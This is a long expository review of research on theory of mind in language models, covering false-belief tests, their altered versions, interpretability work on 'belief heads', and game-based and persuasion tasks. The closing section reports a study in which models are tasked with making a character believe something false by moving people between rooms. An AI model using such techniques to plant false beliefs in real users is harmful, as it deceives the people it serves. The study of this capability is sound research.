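### How much the failures prove

Kosinski objects that Ullman took only two of the 40 tasks and looked for versions that models would fail, which doesn't show how common such failures are. He adds that a model may fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't grasp transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) tested that suggestion in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* by modifying the story step by step, and found that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) note in *Understanding Large Language Models* that many of the errors disappear when the text spells this out. For these errors at least, the models had trouble with the physical situation rather than with the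 idea that Sam has beliefs.

People also find the alterations harder than Ullman assumed. Strachan and colleagues gave them to 757 adults, who failed half of them. Nobody would conclude that these adults lack a theory of mind, which undermines drawing that conclusion about a model that fails an altered story. But the adults still did significantly better than the models. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) recommends measuring human performance on every altered test instead of assuming that it is perfect, so Ullman has partly revised his own assumption.

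Hu and colleagues add that altering a story makes it longer and more complicated, and that readers draw conclusions from what a writer chooses to mention. If a text specifies that Sam can neither smell nor taste what is in the transparent bag, a reader may suspect that she is relying on the label. A child watching puppets act out the same scene would not get that hint.

Later models pass some altered stories that earlier ones failed. Kosinski's control stories resemble two of Ullman's, and GPT-4 answered both correctly. It gave "popcorn" a probability of 99.6% when the cousin told Sam to ignore the label, and 88.5% when Sam looked into the bag before reading the label. However, the cousin phones after Sam has read the label, while in Ullman's story the character hears a friend's advice first and reads the label last. Ullman had noticed that GPT-3.5 was especially likely to go wrong when the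 character read the label at the end. GPT-4 was less certain in the story that ended with a misleading label, so it may have had a weaker form of the same tendency.

The strongest models of 2026 very probably pass most of Ullman's eight stories, but this would be weaker evidence than it seems because the stories have been public since 2023. Developers may train a model on the examples it failed, which raises its score without teaching it a general way to solve such problems. Hu and colleagues call this "training away". Ullman foresaw the problem and apologised in a footnote for making future researchers' work harder. New alterations to the stories avoid it for a while. Testing open-weight models also helps, because anyone can download them and they stay the same after a test is published.

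### How far the statistics of language go

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models to see how much of people's behaviour on false-belief stories a system could reproduce by learning from text. In one story, David puts wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge either while he is out or while he is there. The text ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to "garage" and "fridge". Each of the 192 passages they wrote mentions both places twice, and they varied which place comes first and which comes last, so that a model could not succeed by counting mentions or repeating the last place named.

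Only 14 of the 41 models reliably shifted their probabilities according to whether the character had seen the move. The best models chose the right place 74.5% of the time and the average was 56.4%, where guessing would give 50%. People scored 82.7%. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. The people in Strachan's study had been close to perfect on false-belief stories, so a human baseline depends on the stories used and how the questions are asked.

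Trott and colleagues then used each model's probabilities to predict individual people's answers. For every model, the predictions improved when the researchers also included whether the character had seen the move. The models' probabilities therefore do not fully capture how people respond to what the character knows.

People and most models shared a smaller bias. They chose the original, wrong place more often after "David thinks the wine is in the" than after "David looks for the wine in the". The size of the effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. English speakers tend to write "he thinks" when he might be wrong, and a system that predicts text can learn this pattern. Language statistics are therefore enough in principle to explain this bias in people, but not people's full sensitivity to what a character has seen.

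The study bears less directly than its title might suggest on whether models that answer correctly represent beliefs. A network that learns from text might still develop something that tracks beliefs, so the results apply only to what these particular models learned from text alone. The largest had around 70 billion parameters, and Trott and colleagues excluded closed frontier models, which they think would plausibly do better. The study also measured only next-word predictions, so the models could not write out a chain of thought, which reasoning models depend on.

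### Beliefs that change during a conversation

The standard stories test a belief at one moment, but people learn things as they talk. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) uses generated conversations in which a speaker changes their mind at a planned point. In one, Alex wants to book a restaurant table and assumes same-day booking is possible, until the manager explains that the restaurant needs 24 hours' notice. The test questions cover what Alex believed before the correction, what Alex believes after it, and when the belief changed. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

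Six models averaged 63.9% accuracy on questions about the belief after the change and 67.5% on when the change happened, but only 27.7% on the belief before it. The best model, Llama 3.3-70B, scored 71.3% on the later belief and 40.9% on the earlier one. Two small Llama models scored 12.1% and 15.6% on the earlier belief, well below chance, probably because they chose the updated belief, which is one of the options in the example question.

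The models' input included the whole conversation, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the pattern. Nguyen and colleagues compare it to recency bias in people, where new information interferes with access to old information. Part of the gap may come from the conversations themselves, because speakers announced their new beliefs with phrases such as "Actually" or "I just realized", while their old beliefs may have been less obvious. Language models also wrote the conversations and checked the questions, and the study has no human baseline. All six models tested are much less capable than the best current models.

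A conversational agent needs to track a user's earlier beliefs as well as their present ones. An assistant that has corrected a user's belief that the server is down may still have to understand why the user deleted half their settings an hour ago. The state estimate described earlier loses past beliefs unless the designers make them part of the state, because each update replaces the old estimate with a new one.

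### Wider question sets

Researchers have built larger question sets to get beyond a handful of familiar stories. Six of them recur in work on training models to reason about minds:

- Hi-ToM uses Sally-Anne-style stories with several characters and asks questions from "Where is it really?" up to the fourth order.
- FANToM consists of conversations that people leave and rejoin, and asks who knows or believes what after missing part of the discussion.
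- OpenToM has longer stories about characters with stated personalities and preferences, and asks about their feelings as well as the locations of objects.
- ToMATO comes from conversations between role-playing language models that write down thoughts hidden from each other, and asks about beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge.
- ToMBench is a broad collection of newly written multiple-choice questions, on which GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people.
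- ExploreToM is the output of the search program described above, which can produce training stories as well as tests.

A larger set of false-belief tests is harder to pass with one simple rule, but it can still contain regularities. Training on the set rewards a model for finding them, as later audits for shortcuts confirmed.

### Matching people's answers or their methods

A model that answers every question in all six sets correctly may or may not have a theory of mind, depending on what the phrase means. Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from differences over that meaning. People observe what someone does and attribute mental states to them. A researcher can ask whether a model attributes the same mental states from the same observations, or whether it reaches them by the same computation. Kosinski, Strachan and Street mainly provide evidence about models' answers,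 while Ullman and Shapira altered the stories to learn how models reach them. Both groups may be right, because a model can match people's answers on a test but arrive at them differently.

Kosinski argued that either models that pass false-belief tests have a theory of mind, or the tests never measured one in people. Hu and colleagues reply with an analogy to the mirror test, in which psychologists put a red dot on the forehead of an animal or child to see whether it recognises itself in a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to pass by raising its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot, but nobody would conclude that the robot recognises itself, or that the test is useless for children. The meaning of a test result depends on what else is known about the test-taker. A child who passes the Sally-Anne test has had far less exposure to language than a language model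 and has almost certainly not read hundreds of versions of the story.

Hu and colleagues want tests to focus on the computation, but psychologists do not agree on what computation humans use, so researchers can hardly conclude that a model fails to match it. People may use inverse planning, or they may instead imagine themselves in the other person's place or recognize some mental states directly from visible cues.

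Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, suggest borrowing methods from research on animals, which can't be asked how they reached an answer. Researchers there rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, one at a time and combine many kinds of evidence. Kosinski's controls were a start, since they ruled out the explanation that a model passes by following a rule that the character is always wrong.

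Street and colleagues are more permissive about the method, arguing that a process unlike the human one should still count if it is general and robust enough. This seems the most useful standard for conversational agents, because it matters much more to the user with the misconfigured server that the assistant's method works for a mistake no test author has thought of than that it reasons as a person would. If having a theory of mind only means giving the answers people give, current models have one for the standard stories. If it requires a general method, correct answers to those stories don't settle whether a model has one, and the failures on altered stories show that several earlier models did not.

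## How models compute an answer about a belief

Researchers can study how a model reaches its answers about beliefs by altering the story it is given. With open-weight models, they can also record the model's internal activity while it processes the story, change part of that activity, and see how this affects the answer.

### Probing and patching

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that list. Much of what the layers add comes from attention heads, small components that copy information from selected earlier tokens to the current one. Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, has 48 layers with 40 heads each, for a total of 1,920. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final token into logits, one score for each possible next token. Raising one answer's logit by 1 relative to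 another's multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7.

Probing means reading a property from this activity. A researcher records the activity for many stories, labels each story (say, by whether the character is mistaken), and trains a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the label. If the probe also works on new stories, the property is decodable. Most researchers use linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the numbers and so can't do much computation themselves.

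A probe may detect information that the model never uses. Causal patching tests whether the model uses it. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves one component's output, and substitutes it for the same component's output on a second prompt. If the answer changes as predicted, that component's output affects the answer.

Patching, which copies a model's internal activity from one prompt into another, is most convincing when it produces an answer that is wrong for both prompts. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B stories in which, for example, Bob fills a jar with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Asked what Carla believes is in the cup, the model answers "coffee". In a second story, Carla comes first and her drink is tea. The researchers copied the activity at the final token from the second story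 into the first. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea". Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. In those layers, the model evidently holds a pointer to the first drink mentioned and has not yet looked up what that drink is.

### Outdated beliefs, photographs and lists

Sahin and colleagues used patching to find out whether Qwen2.5-14B has machinery specifically for beliefs. They wrote matched prompts in which something represents the world and the world then changes:

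| Domain | The representation goes out of date | The representation stays current | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. | Alice watches Bob move the truck, then drives off. | Where would Alice go to find the truck? |
| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture of the truck. Bob then moves it. | Bob moves the truck. The photographer then takes the picture. | Where does the photograph show the truck? |
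| Python | `b = a.copy()`, then `a[1] = 'S'` | `b = a`, then `a[1] = 'S'` | What is `b[1]`? |

In the first Python program, `b` is a separate list that keeps the old value. In the second, `b` is only another name for `a`, so it changes too.

The researchers patched every head at the last token of the prompt, using three kinds of prompt pairs. In the first kind, the representation was out of date in one prompt and current in the other, but the researchers swapped the places so that both prompts had the same right answer. Patching a head that signals only "out of date" should then push the model towards the other place, which is wrong for both prompts. In the second kind, only the right answer differed. In the third, the prompts differed both in the right answer and in whether the representation was out of date.

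The heads that signalled divergence, meaning that a representation no longer matched the world, were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and the heads that retrieved the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. For beliefs, the two groups shared only five heads. Adding each head's effects from the first two kinds of pairs predicted its effect in the third with a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.81 for the divergence effects alone and 0.72 for the answer effects alone. In Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, the divergence heads also came in earlier layers than the answer heads, and the correlation was 0.99.

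The divergence heads were also largely the same across domains. Their pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.90 with the pattern for Python and at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs, so beliefs resembled code more than pictures. But the same heads could still carry a different signal in each domain. To test this, Sahin and colleagues measured how the output of 22 divergence heads differed on average between outdated and current representations. This gave them a direction for each domain, which they added to the heads' output in the other domains, a technique called steering. On belief prompts, the direction taken from beliefs shifted the model towards the other answer by 20.9 logits, the one from photographs by 23.2 and the one from Python by 15.6. The table gives each shift as a percentage of what the domain's own direction achieved:

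| Prompts | Direction from beliefs | Direction from photographs | Direction from Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100 | 111 | 75 |
| Photograph | 68 | 100 | 23 |
| Python | 36 | 39 | 100 |

The belief row supports a shared signal more than any other row does. Even there, a direction from photographs has less than half as much effect on Python questions as a direction from Python itself, so the domains share only part of the signal.

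In the stories, the outdated answer is always the place mentioned first, so the heads might signal that position rather than divergence. To separate the two, Sahin and colleagues wrote pairs of Python programs in which the right answer was in the same position. Patching the heads they had picked out on belief stories still shifted the model's preference.

The divergence signal seems to work partly by directing the attention of the later retrieval heads. Removing it on false-belief prompts made these heads attend more to the truck's new location than to the old one, but the model then named the new location on only 5.3% of these prompts. Adding the signal on true-belief prompts produced the outdated answer 31.1% of the time. So the signal affects the answer, but the model must also transmit the information in other ways.

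### Before the last token

Sahin and colleagues patched heads only at the last token, after the model has processed the whole story. By then, the model may already have computed whether Alice saw the truck move. Beliefs differ most from photographs at this earlier step, because a photograph is out of date if it was taken before the change, while Alice's belief depends on what she saw, heard or guessed.

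Prakash and colleagues found some of this earlier processing. When their stories specified that one character could observe the other, the information stayed at that sentence until about layer 23. By layer 31 it had reached the tokens of the question, where it determined whether the model treated the first character as knowing about the other's drink. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied this step using stories in which two people paint a cup different colours and an onlooker sees only one of them do it. Changing which painter she saw changed the model's answer about her belief in 99% of cases. It is still unknown which components turn what she saw into what she believes, and they could be specific to reasoning about minds.

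*Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system for studying other models that identified "belief heads" in the Pythia and OLMo families. In Pythia-1B, these heads formed during pretraining, along with the ability to answer questions about beliefs. The system ranked heads by how much they mattered for questions about beliefs. The heads that Sahin and colleagues found would also score well on that measure, so showing that a head is specific to beliefs requires a comparison with something that is not a belief.

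A second paper by Steele, Wen and Han (2026), *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, makes that comparison with different models and finds even wider sharing, with no special status for beliefs. A sentence can describe how things are in a painting, how they were yesterday, how they might have been, or how Alice believes them to be. For one such context, the researchers searched for a small part of the model's activity that controls which of two colours the model gives as its answer. They then used the same part to change the answer for the other contexts. On a scale from 0 for a random part to 1 for full control, the transfer averaged 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B.

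### Is there a special system for minds?

People may well differ from these models. Since Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher's work in 2003, researchers have compared how the brain responds to stories about outdated beliefs and to stories about outdated photographs. The right temporo-parietal junction, a region above and behind the right ear, responds more to the stories about beliefs. *Taking common ground into account* reports the same difference in the temporo-parietal junction on both sides of the brain, in the precuneus and in the medial prefrontal cortex. Researchers usually conclude that people have brain regions specialised for thinking about other minds.

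Critics have proposed that the right temporo-parietal junction serves attention, because a nearby area is active when an unexpected event makes people shift their focus. An early comparison suggested that a single region handles both attention and reasoning about beliefs. *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind* (Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2009) repeated the comparison at higher resolution and found two neighbouring regions. The attention account also has trouble explaining the results from the photograph stories. *An evaluation of neurocognitive models of theory of mind* points out that the account predicts no difference between belief stories and photograph stories, because both require readers to turn away from what they know to be true.

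A bigger problem is that the photograph is accurate. It shows where the truck was when someone took the picture, whereas Alice is wrong about where the truck is now. For this reason, *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* calls this the "so-called" false photo task. The region might therefore respond to any clash between two views of the same situation, whether or not one of them belongs to a person, and *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* describes research linking it to non-mental perspectives as well. Alicia Callejas and colleagues asked in 2011 whether the comparison measures theory of mind or working memory.

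The same objection applies to Qwen. A copied list is not mistaken about anything, so the divergence heads' shared function across domains cannot be to detect mistakes. Their function is more likely something like "use the old value". Every character in the belief stories has a belief that used to be true, but the user who asks for a server restart may never have had a true belief about the problem. In that case the model has no old value to use, and these experiments don't show whether the same heads would help.

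Imaging shows that a region is more active for beliefs than for photographs, while patching shows that a head affects the answer. A model could therefore have heads that are more active for beliefs but still answer using heads that it uses for both. Some heads may also matter only for beliefs. In Qwen, 49 heads had a significant divergence effect for beliefs and 19 for photographs, although the threshold for photographs was higher.

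A shared mechanism is compatible with theory of mind as a capacity, since capacities often rest on general-purpose parts. People use ordinary memory to do mental arithmetic, for example. The results are evidence against a dedicated module, but only for the last steps of the computation in two models. They also weaken the standard false-belief test as evidence of theory of mind. If a model can finish the task with the same mechanism it uses to tell a copied list from a renamed one, passing is little evidence that it can handle other things minds do, such as wanting things and drawing their own conclusions.

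### Decodable but not used

Earlier researchers had mostly looked for the beliefs themselves. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral-7B stories like one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or does not. Each story came with a statement about the milk. For each attention head, the researchers trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor would think so. Probes on many heads predicted the truth well. Probes for Noor's view did no better than chance on most heads, but were over 80% accurate on a group of heads in the middle layers. The first probe's target is what a reader who knows everything in the story would believe, although Zhu and colleagues call it the model's own belief.

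They then steered the heads in the direction for "Noor thinks so, but it is false". Mistral's accuracy on false-belief stories rose from 33% to 66%, and the share of scenarios it got right in both versions rose from 31% to 58%. DeepSeek-7B's accuracy on false-belief stories rose from 47% to 74%, but the share it got right in both versions rose only from 37% to 38%. Steering made DeepSeek-7B more likely to give the false-belief answer but did little to improve how well it distinguished stories where that answer was correct from those where it wasn't.

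In later probing work, *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that many attention heads in a model that takes video as input also carry information about a character's beliefs. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes findings by Bortoletto and colleagues that belief representations become more reliable in larger models and after instruction tuning.

However, the first paper by Steele and colleagues shows that even a perfectly accurate probe can mislead researchers about where a model selects between belief and reality. In their prompts, a cup is one colour but Anna believes it is another. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the activity at each colour word could tell with 100% accuracy whether that colour was the believed one or the real one. But the part of that activity that controlled the answer stored only the colour. Changing that part affected answers about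 reality about as much as answers about Anna's belief. The model instead selected between belief and reality at the last word of the question. When the researchers removed the component for belief there, OLMo-2-7B went from giving Anna's colour 96% of the time to never giving it.

### What a chatbot represents about its user

A conversational agent has to represent the person it is talking to, as well as the characters in stories like these. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for an internal representation of the user in Llama-2-Chat-13B. They generated thousands of conversations with role-played users and trained linear probes to read off the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A dashboard displayed these readings during a chat and let the user change them by steering the model's activations.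 None of the four attributes is a mental state, so even a perfect reading would not amount to theory of mind, although it could help a model guess what someone knows.

The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, but Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, shows that this proves little. A probe score needs a floor, the score that a simple classifier reaches from the text alone. A better measure is how much of the remaining room the probe covers:

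$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

For example, researchers trained probes to tell true statements about numbers from false ones, then tested them on statements about translations. The probes scored 0.97, while a classifier that only counts short strings of letters and words scored 0.49, about chance. With a ceiling of 1, $U$ is 0.48 / 0.51 ≈ 0.94, so the model's activity contained much more information about truth than the wording did. For the user attributes, the same kind of classifier scored 0.92 to 0.98, as high as the probes, because the role-played users' lines were meant to reveal the attribute. The probes would have scored just as well whether or not the model represented its user.

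Steering is better evidence, since a change in the replies shows that the activity affects them, but it doesn't show what the activity represents. A direction that separates children's conversations from adults' may represent the user's age, or just a simple writing style that the model tends to match.

In *Enhancing Conversational Agents with Theory of Mind*, Jafari, Hua and colleagues (2025) examined how well Llama 3 models retain information about beliefs, desires and intentions, then manipulated those components to bring replies into line with them. The resulting replies had win rates of 67% for the three-billion-parameter model and 63% for the eight-billion-parameter model, where 50% would mean no improvement. This suggests that the information is useful for writing replies. However, the win rates don't show that the models identified what a particular user believed, because generally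 more attentive replies might also win.

Researchers can also control what a model reports without controlling what it does with the information. In Steele and colleagues' second paper, Qwen2.5-3B was given an object's colour and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things to Ben. Changing one part of the model's internal activity always flipped the colour it reported but never changed who got the object. Changing another part always changed who got the object and flipped the reported colour only 32% of the time. In Falcon3-3B, however, changing the reported colour also changed the recipient about half the time. If beliefs work the same way, developers could correct the activity behind an assistant's answer about what the user believes without changing what the assistant does.

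## Predicting a mind and acting on the prediction

An assistant may correctly say that the user is wrong to think the server is down, and still restart it. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that most theory-of-mind tests for language models miss this failure because they only check answers to questions. Psychologists can test people this way because someone who can predict what another person will do normally uses that prediction when dealing with them, but language models often fail to do so.

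Riemer and colleagues distinguish literal from functional theory of mind. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict other agents' behaviour or the mental states behind it. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's behaviour to the particular agent one is dealing with.

### Error and regret

Literal theory of mind is easy to score: compare the predictions with what the other agent did. For functional theory of mind, Riemer and colleagues use regret, which is the reward of the best response to this partner minus the reward the agent obtained. Over $T$ turns it is:

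$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(r_t^{*} - r_t\right)$$

Here $r_t$ is the agent's reward on turn $t$, and $r_t^{*}$ is the reward the best response would have earned. With the rewards assumed earlier for the server case, explaining the fault to a mistaken user earns 10 and silently fixing it earns 4. An assistant that fixes it silently has a regret of 6, even if it can say exactly what the user believes. In most real conversations nobody knows the best reply, so researchers compare total rewards. Total reward ranks agents in the same order as regret, because the best reward is the same for all of them.

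Some prediction errors do no harm. In the server case, asking is best for any probability of a false belief between 1/6 and 5/6, so an assistant that estimates 0.3 when the correct figure is 0.7 still correctly asks. If the correct figure is 0.80 and the assistant estimates 0.86, the error is smaller, but the assistant explains when it should have asked and loses 0.2 on average. The accuracy of an agent's predictions is therefore an unreliable guide to how well it will act, even when it always acts on them.

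### An opponent who always plays rock

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win earns 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent who always plays rock, paper earns 1 every round. A player who chooses each move with equal probability averages 0, so their regret, the shortfall from playing paper, is 1 per round. Choosing this way is the equilibrium strategy in game theory, since no opponent can exploit it. But a player who follows it doesn't use the opponent's past moves, even after fifty rocks in a row.

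Riemer and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds against opponents that always made the same move. They also calculated what each model would have lost by playing the winning answer to its own predictions:

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
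| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Llama-2 70B Chat predicted its opponent's moves correctly but played only slightly better than chance. The learning program uses a decades-old method that keeps a table of how well each move has worked. It loses a little at the start because it has to try the moves out.

Llama-2 and Mixtral date from 2023. The model in the last row is newer and learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. It played about as well as the learning program but predicted its opponent correctly less than two-thirds of the time. Unlike the older models, it acted better than it predicted. Riemer and colleagues find this puzzling and suggest that training for reasoning may have reduced the model's ability to predict.

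The model did not play well against every opponent. When the opponent's moves depended on the model's own, its regret at rock-paper-scissors rose to 0.906. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate. The model predicted this kind of opponent's moves in that game with 88.9% accuracy, but its regret was still 4.789 per round, compared with 0.248 for the learning program.

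Riemer and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning on these games would easily fix the models' play. However, most services do not train a separate model for each user, so an assistant has to adapt to a new user within the conversation, based on what the user has said and done so far.

### Opponents that adapt

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models against opponents that adapt. It compared 251 people with 2,099 model agents, each a separate run of one of a few models.

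In their first game, the player is an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking when it doesn't. The employer was a program that tracked the employee's habits and also anticipated how the employee would react to its own. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 shirked in 95% of the 150 rounds and DeepSeek's chat model in 99%. The researchers then told the models to predict the employer's choice before making their own:

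| Model | Payoff with ordinary prompt | Payoff when predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | above chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | about chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | below chance |

People earned about 27. GPT-4.1 matched them when it predicted first, and GPT-5, a reasoning model, earned 26.6 without any such instruction.

The result for GPT-4.1 is consistent with the idea that thinking about an opponent improves play. DeepSeek and Gemini also earned much more, although their predictions were no better than chance. The prompt may have helped them by breaking a habit. DeepSeek went from working in 1% of rounds to 40%, and an employer has less to exploit when it can't count on the employee to shirk. Across all the groups, including the people, those that switched more often between working and shirking earned more. A higher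 payoff after a prompt to think about the opponent is therefore weak evidence of better mind-reading unless the predictions also improve.

The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with the moves renamed J, Q and Z so that the models could not rely on familiar associations. The opponents were programs that reasoned at one of three depths, from not modelling the player at all to expecting the player to model them. The best strategy is to reason one step deeper than the opponent. GPT-5 outscored people against all three, and its scores rose as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people's scores fell slightly.

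Sohail and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to each player's choices to estimate how deeply the player was reasoning. GPT-5's choices matched reasoning one step deeper than the opponent's in all three cases. People's choices clearly matched this pattern only against the simplest opponent. However, players who more often seemed to reason at the right depth did not score significantly higher, so the estimated depth may not explain GPT-5's advantage. GPT-5 also had a list of the last ten rounds, whereas people had to remember them and move within three seconds.

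GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and is no longer among the strongest models. Language models did fail to beat a predictable opponent in 2023, but this is not a lasting limit.

### From what people believe to what they do

To act on a user's beliefs, an assistant has to work out what the user will do because of them. Yuling Gu and colleagues tested this step in 2024 with SimpleToM, a set of very short stories. In one, a can of Pringles in a supermarket contains moldy chips. Mary picks up the can and walks to the cashier. The model has to answer three questions:

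1. Does Mary know about the mold?
2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mold?
3. She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

GPT-4o correctly answered over 95% of the first type of question, about half of the second and about 15% of the third. In effect, it answered that Mary could not know about the mold, and then that she was wrong to buy the chips. When the researchers reminded it of its earlier answer and told it to reason about what the character knew, its accuracy on the last two types rose above 90%. So it could use what the character knew to answer those questions, but usually didn't unless prompted. Some of the training methods described later reward models for linking what a character sees, believes and does.

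By the definition above, such results are failures of literal theory of mind, because the model only predicts or judges Mary's behaviour and never has to act itself. Researchers often describe them as failures of functional theory of mind. SimpleToM shows that literal theory of mind can be inconsistent, since a model that is right about a belief may be wrong about the action that follows from it.

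The same applies to the harder task in Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *DialToM*, which uses real conversations from counselling, emotional support and persuasion. In the easier task, a model reads part of a conversation and picks out what one speaker believes, wants, intends, feels or knows, or how far they trust the other. In the harder task, it sees only a description of the speaker's mental state, without the conversation, and has to choose which of four continuations actually followed. These are the scores on counselling conversations, where guessing would give 25%:

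| Model | Inferring the mental state | Choosing the continuation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5 | 93.5% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.7% | 83.1% |

A model that could not use the description should still score about 25%, so scores far below that mean something drew the models towards the wrong continuations. GPT-4o wrote the wrong continuations to resemble the right one, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that traces of its style may remain. When they took the wrong options from unrelated conversations instead, GPT-5 scored 94.9%, but a model can solve that version just by matching topics.

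A professional counsellor answered all 20 questions in a sample of the hard ones correctly, and a second expert got 80%, so the questions can be answered. But ordinary checkers disagreed so often that the researchers kept only 54% of the original questions. The models also did better as the researchers restored more of the conversation, which a real assistant would have. The low scores are therefore good evidence that most of these models cannot predict what a person will say next from only a description of their mental state when the answer choices are similar. They are weaker evidence about how the models would handle a live conversation.

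Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning also helped a weaker model, Mistral 24B. With references to the answer options masked, Gemini's reasoning raised Mistral's score from 5.9% to 60%, while GPT-5's raised it only to 7%. Part of the gain from Gemini's reasoning may come from Mistral inferring the answer from Gemini's conclusion, because the text still argued against the wrong options.

### Choosing the same word

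Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested whether models can act on what a partner knows, using a game from researchers at Google. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words. They win if they choose the same word without communicating. In one scenario, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". A word that each player can expect the other to choose is called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling, and which word that is depends on who knows what:

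| What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | stitches | It fits both of them. |
| The tailor knows about the surgeon, but the surgeon does not know about the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon can only go by their own profession, and the tailor can anticipate this. |
| Neither knows the other's profession | bicycle | It depends on neither profession. |

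Both players also know which of these situations they are in. The researchers ran 1,260 games with 14 models. When both players knew everything, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always settled on the expected word, but most models did so in fewer than half their games. When one player knew less, Gemini 3.1 Pro was still almost perfect, while most others succeeded 20–30% of the time. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in one game in 16, so these models did better than chance. When they failed, it was usually because the player who knew more made the tailor's mistake of ignoring the partner's ignorance and choosing "fabric" or "stitches".

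When neither player knew the other's profession, nearly all the models failed unless the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew. Even with that prompt, most succeeded only 10–30% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled without it. Typically, at least one player chose the word for its own profession, which its partner had no way of knowing. The researchers' answer is less clearly the only sensible one here. A player could defend "stitches" because it goes with two of the other words, and without human results, nobody knows how often people would choose "bicycle".

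The study has only ten scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, so its word associations helped determine the right answers, which may have favoured it. It also judged the models' written reasoning. Its judgments don't affect the success rates, which depend only on the words chosen, but they do affect the explanation of the failures. In many failed games, it found that the player had kept track of who knew what but went wrong in choosing a word.

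### Changing what someone believes

An assistant often needs to change the user's mind as well as understand it. In 2025 Jared Moore and colleagues published MindGames, in which a player has to persuade someone to change their choice by telling them relevant facts. The player first has to find out what that person knows and wants. People succeeded 11% more often than o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. When the researchers revealed the other person's preferences at the start, o1-preview did better than people. It could plan the persuasion but was worse than people at discovering what it needed to know. Moore and colleagues suggest that people have an implicit model of how others make choices, which leads them to ask about preferences.

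An assistant can also change people's beliefs by controlling what they see. In the usual false-belief test, a model reads a story and says what a character believes. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, instead give the model a goal, such as making Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she isn't. The model can move people and objects between rooms. One solution is to bring both of them into the break room, send Liam out and then send Ava somewhere else.

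The researchers gave six models 600 such tasks, and 40 people attempted 15 each. For every task they also wrote a conventional version, with a story and questions about the same beliefs. These are the results on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief:

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Achieved the goal by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
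| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |

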